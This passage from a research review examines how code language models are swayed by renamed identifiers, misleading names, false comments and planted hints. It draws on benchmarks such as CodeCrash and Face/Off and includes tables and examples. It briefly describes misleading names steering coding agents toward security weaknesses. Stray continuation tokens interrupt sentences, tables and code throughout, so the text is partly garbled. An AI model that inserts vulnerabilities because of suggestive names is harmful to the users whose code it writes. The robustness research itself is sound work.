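Some of the loss may have come from memorised answers. To check, Le and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new inputs, then counted how often models still gave the old outputs. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the old output by chance.

On contest solutions, Llama 4 Maverick gave old outputs less often after renaming. DeepSeek V3 never gave old outputs on these programs, and it lost the least accuracy on them after renaming. Both results fit the idea that familiar names help a model retrieve a stored answer.

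But lost recall can't explain every result in the table. For Llama 4 Maverick, misleading names cut the number of old outputs from nine to three, while look-alike names cut it only to five. If lost recall were the main cause of the model's errors, misleading names should have lowered accuracy at least as much as look-alike names did. Instead, they lowered it by 5 points, compared with 24 for look-alike names.

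The paper gives the number of old outputs but not the accuracy on the new inputs under each kind of name. That accuracy would be more informative, because if renaming also lowered scores on the new inputs, a failure to recall the old outputs could not explain that loss.

Le and colleagues released their renamed classes as a dataset called ClassEval-Obf, which they recommend as a test that is harder to pass from memory. That should be true for models trained before its release, but the new names are fixed, so later models could learn them along with the answers. They also write that ClassEval-Obf reduces the performance drops seen on ClassEval. This claim is hard to interpret because each drop is the difference between a score on the original classes and a score on the renamed ones.

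### Summaries need names more than predictions do

The same models depended on names much more when summarising classes. GPT-4o rated the summaries, and Le and colleagues converted its ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. After renaming, scores for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o itself, from 86.2 to 66.4 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 87.2 to 72.1 for Qwen3-Coder and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3. On contest solutions, scores fell by only about 3 points on average.

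Removing the original names took less information away from the contest solutions, because their variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval, and the algorithm often shows what the code is for. One solution compares the characters at opposite ends of a string and puts the smaller of the two in both places. The summary described it as turning the string into a palindrome, whether or not the variables had their original names.

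It is often impossible to tell the purpose of a class from what its code does. A class that adds and subtracts numbers and keeps the total from going below zero might track a bank balance or a shop's stock, and perhaps only the names distinguish the two.

Output prediction did not show the same contrast between the two sets. With neutral names, Llama 4 Maverick lost 15 points on contest solutions and gained 2 on classes. The other three models lost an average of 4.3 points on contest solutions and 5.7 on classes.

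The summary scores also have weaknesses. GPT-4o graded its own summaries as well as the other models'. The published averages combine the different renaming schemes, so a low score can mean that the summaries missed the code's purpose or that they repeated a false one suggested by the names.

### Predicting how changed software will respond

The contest programs compute one answer and keep nothing for the next call. Much real software is stateful, meaning it stores information between requests, so its response depends on earlier ones. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested predictions about six small stateful Python services, including a bank ledger, a shopping cart and a rate limiter, which rejects requests once a user has made too many.

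In each of the 255 scenarios, a model sees a service's code and a history of calls and responses. It also learns of one change, either a small edit to the code or a new value for some stored data. It then predicts the responses to 40 further calls, and Zhang runs the changed service to find the correct responses.

In one scenario, an edit replaces a 0 with a 1, and the rate limiter starts to reject requests of size 1 that it would have accepted. This also lowers later counts, because the rejected requests no longer add to them.

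A model could ignore the change and still get 75.7% of all responses right, because most calls are unaffected. The main score therefore covers only the calls whose response the change alters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between 54% and 62% when the prompt included the correct responses to earlier calls, and between 23% and 33% when it didn't.

Three of the services use algorithms from public libraries, which a model might recognise by name. In copies of the 210 code-edit scenarios, Zhang replaced the names of services, operations and stored data with neutral labels such as `SvcAUT`, `op00` and `st00`. Zhang left local variables, comments and error messages unchanged, so many textual cues remained. Kimi K2.5 scored 2.7 points lower on these copies (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.6 points).

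Zhang ran Kimi K2.5 twice on the original code and twice on the renamed code, all on the same day. The repeat runs show how often the model's predictions change even when the code stays the same. The two original runs gave the same prediction 65.4% of the time, while an original run and a renamed run agreed 61.0% of the time. Comparing just one run of each would therefore overstate the effect of renaming, since 39% of the predictions changed but about 35% would have changed anyway.

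The two renamed runs agreed with each other only 60.6% of the time, no more than they agreed with the original runs. Renaming seems to have made Kimi K2.5's answers slightly less stable rather than pushing it toward particular wrong answers, since that should have made the renamed runs more alike.

Changed answers can also cancel out in an average, as they did in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's tests. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), small models wrote formal checks for hardware designs. After neutral renaming, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite scored 9.8 points higher overall, yet it failed on 19.5% of the cases it had got right before. When parentheses that didn't alter the logic were added instead, it failed on 27.0% of those cases. Because an edit that has nothing to do with names can also change answers, a changed answer after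 renaming is weak evidence that the model relied on a name's meaning.

On CTE-Bench calls that the change should have affected, 34.3% of DeepSeek V4-Flash's errors and 28.4% of Kimi K2.5's were exactly what the unchanged service would have returned. For code edits, this happened even though the prompt pointed out the edited line. Some of these errors probably came from ignoring the change, while others may have come from missing only an indirect effect, such as the lower count after a refused request. This pattern does not point to names as the cause, and Zhang does not report whether renaming made such errors more or less common.

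The two models also made the opposite mistake. In matched scenarios where the change affected no responses, they got more than a fifth of their predictions wrong, even though repeating the old service's behaviour would have been right every time.

Kimi K2.5 was the only model tested on the renamed code, and its reasoning was switched off in these tests. On the original code, with correct earlier responses available, switching reasoning on raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score from 62.3% to 81.1% on 233 scenarios. The 2.7-point loss may therefore be a poor guide to how a reasoning model would respond to the same renaming.

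### Renaming whole projects

Another test on fairly recent models measured bug fixing instead of prediction. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. For each report, a coding agent (a model that can search and edit files and run commands) has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

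The researchers placed a translator between the agent and the project. It showed the agent new names for files, classes and functions, and converted the agent's commands back to the real names. For example, `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, became `LedgerSuite`. The new names are plausible words with the wrong associations, so the renaming is closer to misleading than neutral. The researchers did not test placeholder names, which would have separated the effect of losing familiar names from the effect of false ones.

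With the new names, the share of bugs fixed fell from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Rewording the bug report, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug each did less harm. The agents also took 33% to 112% more actions after the renaming.

Much of the extra work went into finding the right place in the code. In one Django case, with all the changes applied together, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and still produced the same fix. With the original names, it had searched for a familiar method in a familiar folder and found the fault almost at once. It could run the code in both versions, so its trouble was mainly in finding the fault, and the case is weak evidence of whether it trusted names over behaviour.

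The agents probably knew these projects from training. In a separate check, human experts gave models parts of each bug report but no access to the code. Each model produced specific details that were not in the prompt, such as the files involved or the logic of the fix, on more than 65% of its tasks. Familiarity may also explain why GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points when Spiess and colleagues changed the names in CRUXEval's functions, and about as many when they changed the structure instead.

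To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues used 110 bug reports that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model fixed 17.3% of them both with the original code and with all the changes combined. On the older tasks, the same changes had lowered its score from 46.8% to 35.6%. This supports the view that familiarity caused the earlier loss, but the new set is small and hard. The model fixed only 19 of the new bugs, so a proportional loss would have been four or five bugs, which chance could easily hide.

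Few tests of output prediction from 2026 change only the names in the code. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) found that four small open models lost about 6 to 12 points on altered Java programs. Their figures combine the effects of renaming, added code that does nothing, and rearranged control flow, so they don't show how much of the loss came from the names.

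## Do wrong answers follow what the names say?

The accuracy scores in *When Names Disappear* can't show whether the models' wrong answers followed the false names. Shen and colleagues tested this in their Face/Off experiments, released as a preprint in September 2026. They gave each program the names from another program and checked whether the models' answers moved toward that other program.

### Borrowed names

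Shen and colleagues pick a second program, the donor, at random. The donor's function name replaces the original function name, its first parameter replaces the first parameter, and so on. Suppose the donor for `largest_price` is a function that counts words. The result might look like this:

```python
def count_words(text):
    total = text[0]
    for word in text:
        if word > total:
            total = word
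    return total
```

The renamed code still returns 5 for [3, 5, 2]. To check that only names have changed, the researchers compare the two versions' syntax trees, which are structured records of a program's statements and operations. The trees must match everywhere except at the names. They leave names defined outside the snippet unchanged, because the snippet doesn't show what those names refer to.

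Nobody checked that each donor did something very different from the original, so a few borrowed names may fit quite well. If anything, that would make the measured effects too small.

Most of the tests used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of open-source functions with their descriptions. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

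### The true description or the donor's

In the clearest test, a model saw a function and chose between a description of it and a description of the donor. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last two columns show the lost cue (original minus neutral) and active misdirection (neutral minus misleading), both calculated before rounding.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names | Lost cue | Active misdirection |
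|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 | 11.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 |

Three of the four models did almost as well when the names were made meaningless, so they didn't need the names to choose correctly. They did 20 to 25 points worse with the donor's names. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large across about 600 functions.

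These results differ sharply from those for output prediction in *When Names Disappear*, where active misdirection never exceeded 2.7 points and was sometimes negative. The difference between the tasks could explain this. The output-prediction prompts told the models to work through the code step by step, and a false name is little help in calculating a number. When matching code to a description, a model can compare words with words, and the donor's names match the donor's description.

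One weakness of the design, though, is that it offers only two descriptions, so every wrong answer is the donor's and the directional test adds nothing to the accuracy score. A model that guessed because the contradictory names confused it would also pick the donor's description half the time. GPT-3.5's 52.4% is about what guessing on every function would give, and GPT-4o-mini would have scored about 76% if it had guessed on 48% of the functions and got the rest right. A score well below 50% would have ruled out guessing as the explanation, but no model scored that low. A third description, unrelated to either program, would have helped to distinguish models that guessed from models that the names misled.

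It is also unclear what the models relied on when they chose correctly. Names from outside the snippet stayed in place, and a call to something like `send_email` makes a function's purpose easier to guess even if everything else is called `var1`. So the models may have been choosing partly between the donor's words and the remaining original words, rather than between words and behaviour.

To test these outside names separately, Shen and colleagues added a line that gave each outside object a new local name, and used the new name in the rest of the function. Models' accuracy at judging whether a description matched the code was 2 to 4 points lower than on neutrally named code with a similar but useless extra block. The old names still appeared once, in the added line, so this drop probably understates how much those names help.

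In that matching task, the model saw a single description and answered yes or no. GPT-4o-mini accepted the true description for 77% of functions with the original names, 59% with neutral names and 39% with the donor's names. Neutral names lowered its acceptance rate here but did not hurt it in the two-way choice, probably because a yes-or-no answer depends on how sure the model needs to be before it says yes. Without helpful names, it could still tell which of two descriptions fitted better.

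Llama 3 also made the opposite mistake. It rejected every mismatched description when the names were neutral, but accepted 18% of them when the names came from a donor.

### Summaries moved part of the way

Models can make more kinds of mistakes when they write a summary than when they choose between two descriptions. Shen and colleagues asked the models to summarise each function in one sentence, then measured how many words the summary shared with the true description, the donor's description and a random unrelated one. If the donor's names only caused confusion, the summaries should have shared no more words with the donor's description than with the random one.

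They were closer to the donor's description than to the random one, but closest to the true one. The order was the same when the researchers replaced the human descriptions with the models' own summaries of the original program and of the donor. This is better evidence of direction than the two-way choice, because random confusion should not bring the answers closer to the donor's description than to a random one.

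Greater overlap with the donor's description is weaker evidence that the models misunderstood the code. A summary can repeat a borrowed name while describing the behaviour correctly, and the name alone would raise the overlap. The averages also don't show whether most summaries moved slightly towards the donor's description or a few switched to it completely.

The main summary score was ROUGE-L, which rewards a summary for containing the same words as the reference in the same order. Losing the original names lowered this score more than gaining false ones. GPT-4o-mini's score out of 100 fell from 17.8 to 14.4 with neutral names and to 13.7 with the donor's. The other three main models also lost more when neutral names replaced the originals than when the donor's names replaced the neutral ones. This makes sense because the original names contain part of the right answer.

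Another result from the same paper shows that this score may have little to do with following code. Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each program into random order, keeping the original names. GPT-3.5's summaries of these shuffled programs scored 15.0 for resemblance to the reference, the same as its summaries of intact programs with neutral names.

The researchers also replaced one name at a time. Average summary scores were 16.8 after replacing a function name, 18.5 after replacing a parameter and 19.0 after replacing a local variable. Function names appeared 1.1 times per program on average, less often than the other two kinds, so the number of changed tokens doesn't explain why replacing them gave the lowest scores. A function's name often states the purpose of the whole function in two or three words, which is also what a one-sentence summary has to do, so the result may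 not apply to output prediction. There, a misnamed variable in the middle of a calculation could matter more.

### Finishing a half-written function

In the code completion task, the models received the first lines of a function from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and had to write the rest. They didn't see the problem's description, and hidden tests checked whether the finished function worked.

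| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Neutral names cost at most about 4 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. The donor's names cost another 10 to 32.

One example shows what such a failure can look like. The original function calculates the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers in a list from their mean. With the donor's names, GPT-3.5 saw this beginning:

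```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

GPT-3.5 completed the function with code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference between the counts. For [1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0], the right answer is 1.0, but this code returns 0. With neutral names, GPT-3.5 completed the function correctly.

Shen and colleagues treat this as a case of following names against the evidence in the code. But that evidence is only one line, which calculates an average, because the rest of the function hasn't been written yet. A programmer who found an unfinished function called `even_odd_count` would probably also conclude that it was meant to count even and odd numbers, and that the first line was a mistake. The right completion depends on what the author intended, and names are good evidence of that.

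A companion example has the same problem. The researchers swapped two of the program's own names, calling the function `mean` and the variable that held the average `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5 immediately returned that variable and failed the tests. The researchers suggest that it relied on the variable's name, but returning the average also fits the function's new name.

The completion scores show that false names influence what a model writes, but they are a doubtful measure of whether it misreads what existing code does.

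### When nearby code settles the answer

Using names helps to some degree in all the tasks so far. To test models when names aren't needed, Shen and colleagues asked them for the type of a variable, such as whole number, text or list. From 217 Python projects, they chose 317 variables whose types can be worked out from nearby code. For example, a variable that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 in a loop holds a whole number, even if its name is `file_path`.

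They removed comments, docstrings and type labels that would have given the answer away. Then they changed only the name of the variable in question, either to a placeholder or to a real name that programmers use for a different type. The models chose from 15 types, with these percentages correct:

| Model | Original name | Neutral name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
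| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

The effects are small and vary in direction. Only one difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with misleading names than with neutral ones (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 9.8), although misdirection by the names would be expected to lower its score.

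This result deserves as much weight as the large drops in the other tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were tested in both. They often picked the donor's description, but they mostly ignored a false name when a nearby line made the answer clear. Like a sensible reader, they may rely on names mainly when the code is hard to follow.

The comparison doesn't prove that explanation, however. The type test changed one name and left the others accurate, while the other tasks replaced every eligible name. Names may also suggest a purpose more strongly than they suggest a type. Many of the questions were easy, with scores for basic types near the maximum, so false names were unlikely to cause many errors. Most of the changes involved dictionaries, which are harder to recognise. A test that varied the difficulty of the code but kept the same false names would show more directly when models fall back on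 names.

Renaming can change a model's type predictions. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) kept editing programs, including by renaming, until a code model got a type wrong. In one program, changing `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict `Repository`, a type it had made up. Because the paper searched for failures, its results don't show how often renaming changes an answer.

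### Attempts to reduce the effect

If models follow false names only because they don't expect them, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt for summaries, separately and together. One gave examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. The other told the model that someone might have altered the names, and asked it to replace them with neutral ones before answering.

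Several scores with the donor's names improved, and scores with the original names hardly changed, so the additions did little harm apart from lengthening the prompt. But no combination closed the gap between the two. For GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, even the best result stayed below the score for code that already had neutral names. A model that fully replaced the false names and then ignored them should have reached that score. These models may have fallen short because the false names were still in the prompt.

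The researchers instead changed the training data for three smaller models. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for summaries after training on ordinary code, code with neutral names, or an equal mixture of the two.

| Model | Training code | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Ordinary | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| CodeBERT | Neutral | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
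| CodeT5 | Ordinary | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| CodeT5 | Neutral | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Ordinary | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Neutral | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on neutral names raised scores under false names by 3 to 4 points and lowered scores under honest names by 1 to 2. Training on the mixture kept most of the performance on honest names and helped with neutral names about as much as fully neutral training did, but it gained less than 1 point under false names. The mixed models seem to have learned to work without relying on names when the names were neutral, but to keep using names that looked meaningful, which half of their training examples rewarded.

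A simpler remedy is to have an ordinary program, rather than the model, replace all the names first. In the two-way choice, this would have raised GPT-4o-mini's score on falsely named code from 76% to 99% without lowering its score on accurately named code. But GPT-3.5 would have lost more than 11 points on accurately named code, and every model would have written worse summaries. Whether to replace the names therefore depends on the task and on how likely the names are to be false.

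The exact figures may not be reliable, because the paper gives two scores for GPT-3.5 on the yes-or-no task with neutral names, 67.6% and 71.5%. The higher score matches the one GPT-3.5 got when near-synonyms replaced the names, so it may be a copying error. All the programs were short, and the models had no way to run them during the tests.

### Newer tests of direction

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) ran a directional test on output prediction, a task Shen and colleagues did not include. Abdelsalam's team wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first, the words and the code agreed. In the second, they changed a word in a name or comment, such as "even" to "odd". In the third, they left the words alone and changed the code.

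Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, predicted 73% to 89% of the outputs correctly when the words and the code agreed, and 33% to 64% when they conflicted. Up to 49% of all answers matched what the false words implied, depending on the model and the kind of conflict, and these answers often outnumbered the correct ones.

The pattern held when the models wrote tests for the same functions. Of the expected results they wrote, 18% to 42% followed the false words and 9% to 23% were wrong in some other way.

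These percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary misnamed code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a conflicting pair only if it misled at least one of the four models. Some functions return only True or False, so any wrong Boolean answer matches the misleading name or comment. They didn't include a version with neutral names, so we can't tell how often the models would have given the same answers anyway. The set also mixes names with comments, so we can't separate their effects.

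A more natural case comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. They used an AI agent to search a model's answers to mostly real user prompts for odd behaviour, then to edit the prompts until it found the cause. One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025, to explain an animation script containing this JavaScript function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
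  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying it by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said the range runs from `min` to `max`, as the names suggest. The agent then tried other parameter names, with 30 answers for each prompt.

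| Parameter names | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

The more strongly the two names together suggested the limits of a range, the more often Gemma made the mistake. Its answers typically explained each step of the calculation correctly but then gave a range that contradicted the explanation. Even when the agent added a comment explaining what the two parameters did, 73% of the answers were wrong.

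This is one function, which the agent picked because the answers were strange, and Gemma answered without a separate reasoning stage. It doesn't show how common such errors are. But it is the cleanest demonstration that a name can determine which wrong answer a model gives, because there is a neutral version to compare against, the name implies a specific answer, and nobody wrote the code to fool a model.

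Names in existing code can also influence what newer systems write. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents introduced a particular security weakness in 31.1% of attempts on average when names in the surrounding code suggested it, compared with 11.8% when the names were random and 6.6% when they were neutral.

Results were more mixed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in any of these tests. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave it programs in which quantities had the wrong names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes things apart. The model overrode the wrong names in every test when the code was readable. But when it had to reconstruct readable code from a deliberately scrambled version, it kept wrong names in every run of the basic test, often next to a comment that correctly described the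 calculation.

Wrong names also survived in all nine runs where the prompt told the model to check them, including three that warned of deliberately false names. Asking for a fresh implementation instead of a reconstruction cut the share of wrong names that survived from 100% to at most 20% in one program and to zero in the other. This is a small case study, with one author and two programs, but a model that writes "attraction" in the code and "repulsion" in the comment has evidently worked out what the code does. It may have kept the wrong name because it treated the task as recovering the original text. If so, the name in its output is poor evidence that it was misled.

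## Do models believe comments and hints that contradict the code?

A name has room for only a word or two about behaviour, but a comment can make a whole statement, such as "this loop has no effect", that is plainly false. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such statements change the outputs that models predict.

The researchers used all 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench's execution task. Software stripped any comments from each program to create a baseline version, then made one kind of change and ran the program to check that it still worked. The 17 main models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, and date from 2024 or early 2025. They tested three reasoning models separately.

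### False descriptions and false hints

CodeCrash has three kinds of false wording. In `largest_price`, which returns 5 for [3, 5, 2], they might look like this:

| Kind of wording | Example |
|---|---|
| False comment | `result = prices[0]  # 'result' plays no part in the output` |
| False printed message | `print("'result' plays no part in the output")` |
| False hint | `return result  # The return value is 3` |

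GPT-4o drafted the false comments, and the researchers selected ones general enough to fit almost any program. Most say that a variable, loop or condition does nothing. Comments on a return line often say that the function always returns zero or an empty value.

The printed messages contain the same sort of claim, but in an instruction that displays text. They add to what appears on the screen, so they don't strictly preserve the code's behaviour, but they don't affect the returned value, which the model has to predict.

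GPT-4o wrote each false hint for one question. Given the function, the input and the correct output, it produced a wrong output that looked plausible. A model can copy that output as its answer, whereas a false description misleads a model only if the model applies it to the code.

The baseline programs have no comments, so false comments could lower scores because they are false or just because they add text. A control with harmless comments of the same length would have separated these explanations, as neutral renaming does for names. Extra text could matter, because inserting useless code, which contained no false claims, lowered the models' scores by 8 points on CRUXEval. It is a much less likely explanation for losses from a hint, which is a single short comment.

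### Renaming hurt more where names were informative

CodeCrash also includes neutral renaming, in which a call such as `minimumCost(s='0011')` becomes `f(Var_1='0011')`. When models answered directly, the renaming lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench.

Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to the original function names, which are informative in LiveCodeBench but not in CRUXEval.

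On LiveCodeBench, the three models that scored highest with the original names (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) also had the largest losses, of 16 to 18 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B lost less than 2 points. Part of the top models' advantage may therefore have come from recognising the problem by its name.

DeepSeek V3 lost 16 points here. It lost less than 1 point from neutral names in the contest programs that Le and colleagues used, where the prompt asked for step-by-step work. The two sets of programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a model relies on names when it can't work through the code step by step.

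The other structural changes made programs clumsier. Rewriting conditions in a roundabout but equivalent form lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average. Adding useless code lowered them by 8.0 points on CRUXEval but 3.9 on LiveCodeBench, where, according to Lam and colleagues, the surviving names helped models follow the program. Applying all three structural changes together lowered scores by 13.2 points on CRUXEval and 15.5 on LiveCodeBench. Most of that drop is the sum of the separate losses, which add up to 11.8 and 14.0 points, though Lam and colleagues describe it as a compounding effect.

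### Relative falls and percentage points

The published paper's main result is that models' scores fell by an average of 23.2% when they answered directly and 13.8% when they wrote out their steps. These are relative falls, so a drop from 60% to 45%, which is 15 percentage points, counts as a 25% fall.

The headline figures match the plain average of four conditions: false comments, false printed messages, false hints, and the combined structural changes. The structural changes contain no false statements, so the figures don't measure belief in false words alone. Excluding that condition changes the figures only slightly, to about 22.7% and 13.5%.

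The choice between measuring losses in points and as a percentage of the baseline matters more. Writing out steps raised the average baseline score from 57% to 78%, so the same loss in points became a smaller percentage of the baseline. The average loss over the four conditions fell only from 13.0 points to 10.2. Percentage losses have some merit, because a model with more right answers can lose more of them, but they make written steps look more helpful than point losses do.

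The next table gives changes in percentage points for some of the models, with both sets of programs combined.

| Model | How it answered | Baseline score | False comments | False messages | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Directly | 68.8 | −13.3 | −13.6 | −9.3 |
| GPT-4o | With steps | 91.8 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Directly | 72.3 | −6.3 | −6.8 | −18.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With steps | 86.0 | −4.5 | −5.5 | −6.8 |
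| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Directly | 65.4 | −23.7 | −25.9 | −8.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With steps | 89.1 | −5.6 | −12.7 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Directly | 67.8 | −17.5 | −13.0 | −12.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | With steps | 89.5 | −15.9 | −16.8 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Directly | 58.7 | −5.4 | −8.3 | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | With steps | 78.4 | −8.1 | −12.2 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Directly | 48.4 | −18.1 | −16.0 | −6.9 |
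| Qwen2.5 14B | With steps | 70.7 | −24.9 | −30.6 | −7.7 |
| Average of all 17 | Directly | 57.5 | −13.5 | −13.3 | −11.1 |
| Average of all 17 | With steps | 77.6 | −11.0 | −14.6 | −4.6 |

Every model lost accuracy with each kind of false wording. Chance explains at most a small part of the loss, because in the direct tests the three attempts at a question were all right or all wrong about 96% of the time.

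With direct answering, hints reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance about three times as much as false comments did, while for Gemini 2.0 Flash the ratio was reversed. A general tendency to believe comments can't explain both results, since the hints were comments too.

### What written steps changed

Writing out steps helped models most against hints, reducing the average loss from 11.1 points to 4.6. A model that has calculated a value can compare it with the value in the comment.

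Writing out the steps helped much less against false descriptions. The average loss from false comments fell by about 2 points, and the loss from printed messages rose slightly. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B lost more points from both when they wrote out their steps. A model that goes through a program line by line comes across the false claim on the way, so the claim can enter its calculation.

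Qwen2.5-72B followed a false message about a function that counts how often each character appears in a text. The printed message said that the return statement always gives an empty list. The model copied the message into its reasoning steps, counted every character correctly, and then answered with an empty list, explaining that the return statement was "independent of any variables".

Some of the loss from printed messages may come from a limit on answer length. The researchers discarded answers longer than 2,000 tokens, and a model that copies out each message on every pass through a loop would reach that limit sooner.

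In their slides on the published version, Lam and colleagues distinguish being distracted by a false cue from "rationalising" it, or constructing reasons why it must be right. In the Qwen example, the model did some of both. It took in an irrelevant message, then used it to justify an answer that contradicted its own counts.

In other cases, the models made errors without justifying them. One LiveCodeBench function returns the length of the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise and fall by one. For [2, 3, 4, 3, 4] the answer is 4, but the false hint gave 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 4 in its written steps, then stated that the final value was 3. Without the hint, it answered correctly. In another case, GPT-4o worked through a function correctly, then gave an answer based on a false comment that its steps never mentioned.

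These cases show that a model can give the wrong answer even when the right one is already written out. They are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. Lam and colleagues report no test of whether answers shifted toward what the hints claimed, so some of the answers that became wrong may have been wrong in other ways.

### Reasoning models and false hints

The three reasoning models scored above 93% on the baseline programs. OpenAI's o3-mini ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives changes in percentage points, and the last column shows how the average number of tokens per answer changed with a false hint.

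| Model | Programs | Baseline score | False comments | False messages | False hints | Tokens with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | CRUXEval | 97.6 | −4.3 | −1.0 | −10.9 | 213 to 366 |
| o3-mini, low effort | LiveCodeBench | 99.0 | −12.3 | −3.5 | −19.6 | 240 to 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | CRUXEval | 98.1 | −3.5 | +0.9 | −13.1 | 1,311 to 3,108 |
| o3-mini, high effort | LiveCodeBench | 100.0 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 to 3,767 |
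| DeepSeek-R1 | CRUXEval | 95.4 | −3.4 | −0.4 | −2.3 | 922 to 2,216 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench | 99.8 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 906 to 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | CRUXEval | 93.3 | −3.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 1,391 to 2,657 |
| QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 99.0 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 1,518 to 3,713 |

False comments did somewhat more harm than false printed messages, which did almost none. Lam and colleagues conclude that these models treat comments as more authoritative than printed text. The evidence for this is good because the comments and messages contained the same sort of claim.

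DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B kept nearly all their accuracy when given false hints, though they wrote about two to three times as much. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got every LiveCodeBench question right without a hint, but only about 72% right with a false one.

More reasoning made o3-mini less vulnerable to false comments on LiveCodeBench but more vulnerable to false hints. It seems odd that a model able to solve all the questions would give up so many right answers. The limit of 20,000 tokens per answer can't be the main reason. The average answer was 3,767 tokens long, and it would have been at least 5,600 if 28% of the answers had reached the limit. OpenAI doesn't show o3-mini's full reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether the model treated its own calculation as unreliable or treated the value in the comment as the answer the user wanted.

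QwQ-32B's reasoning is visible, and in 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench tasks it ran past 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues examined one of these. The function looks for three numbers, in list order, with the middle one larger than the other two, and returns the smallest sum of any such three, or −1 if there are none. For [6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5], the correct answer is −1, but the false hint gave the answer as 12.

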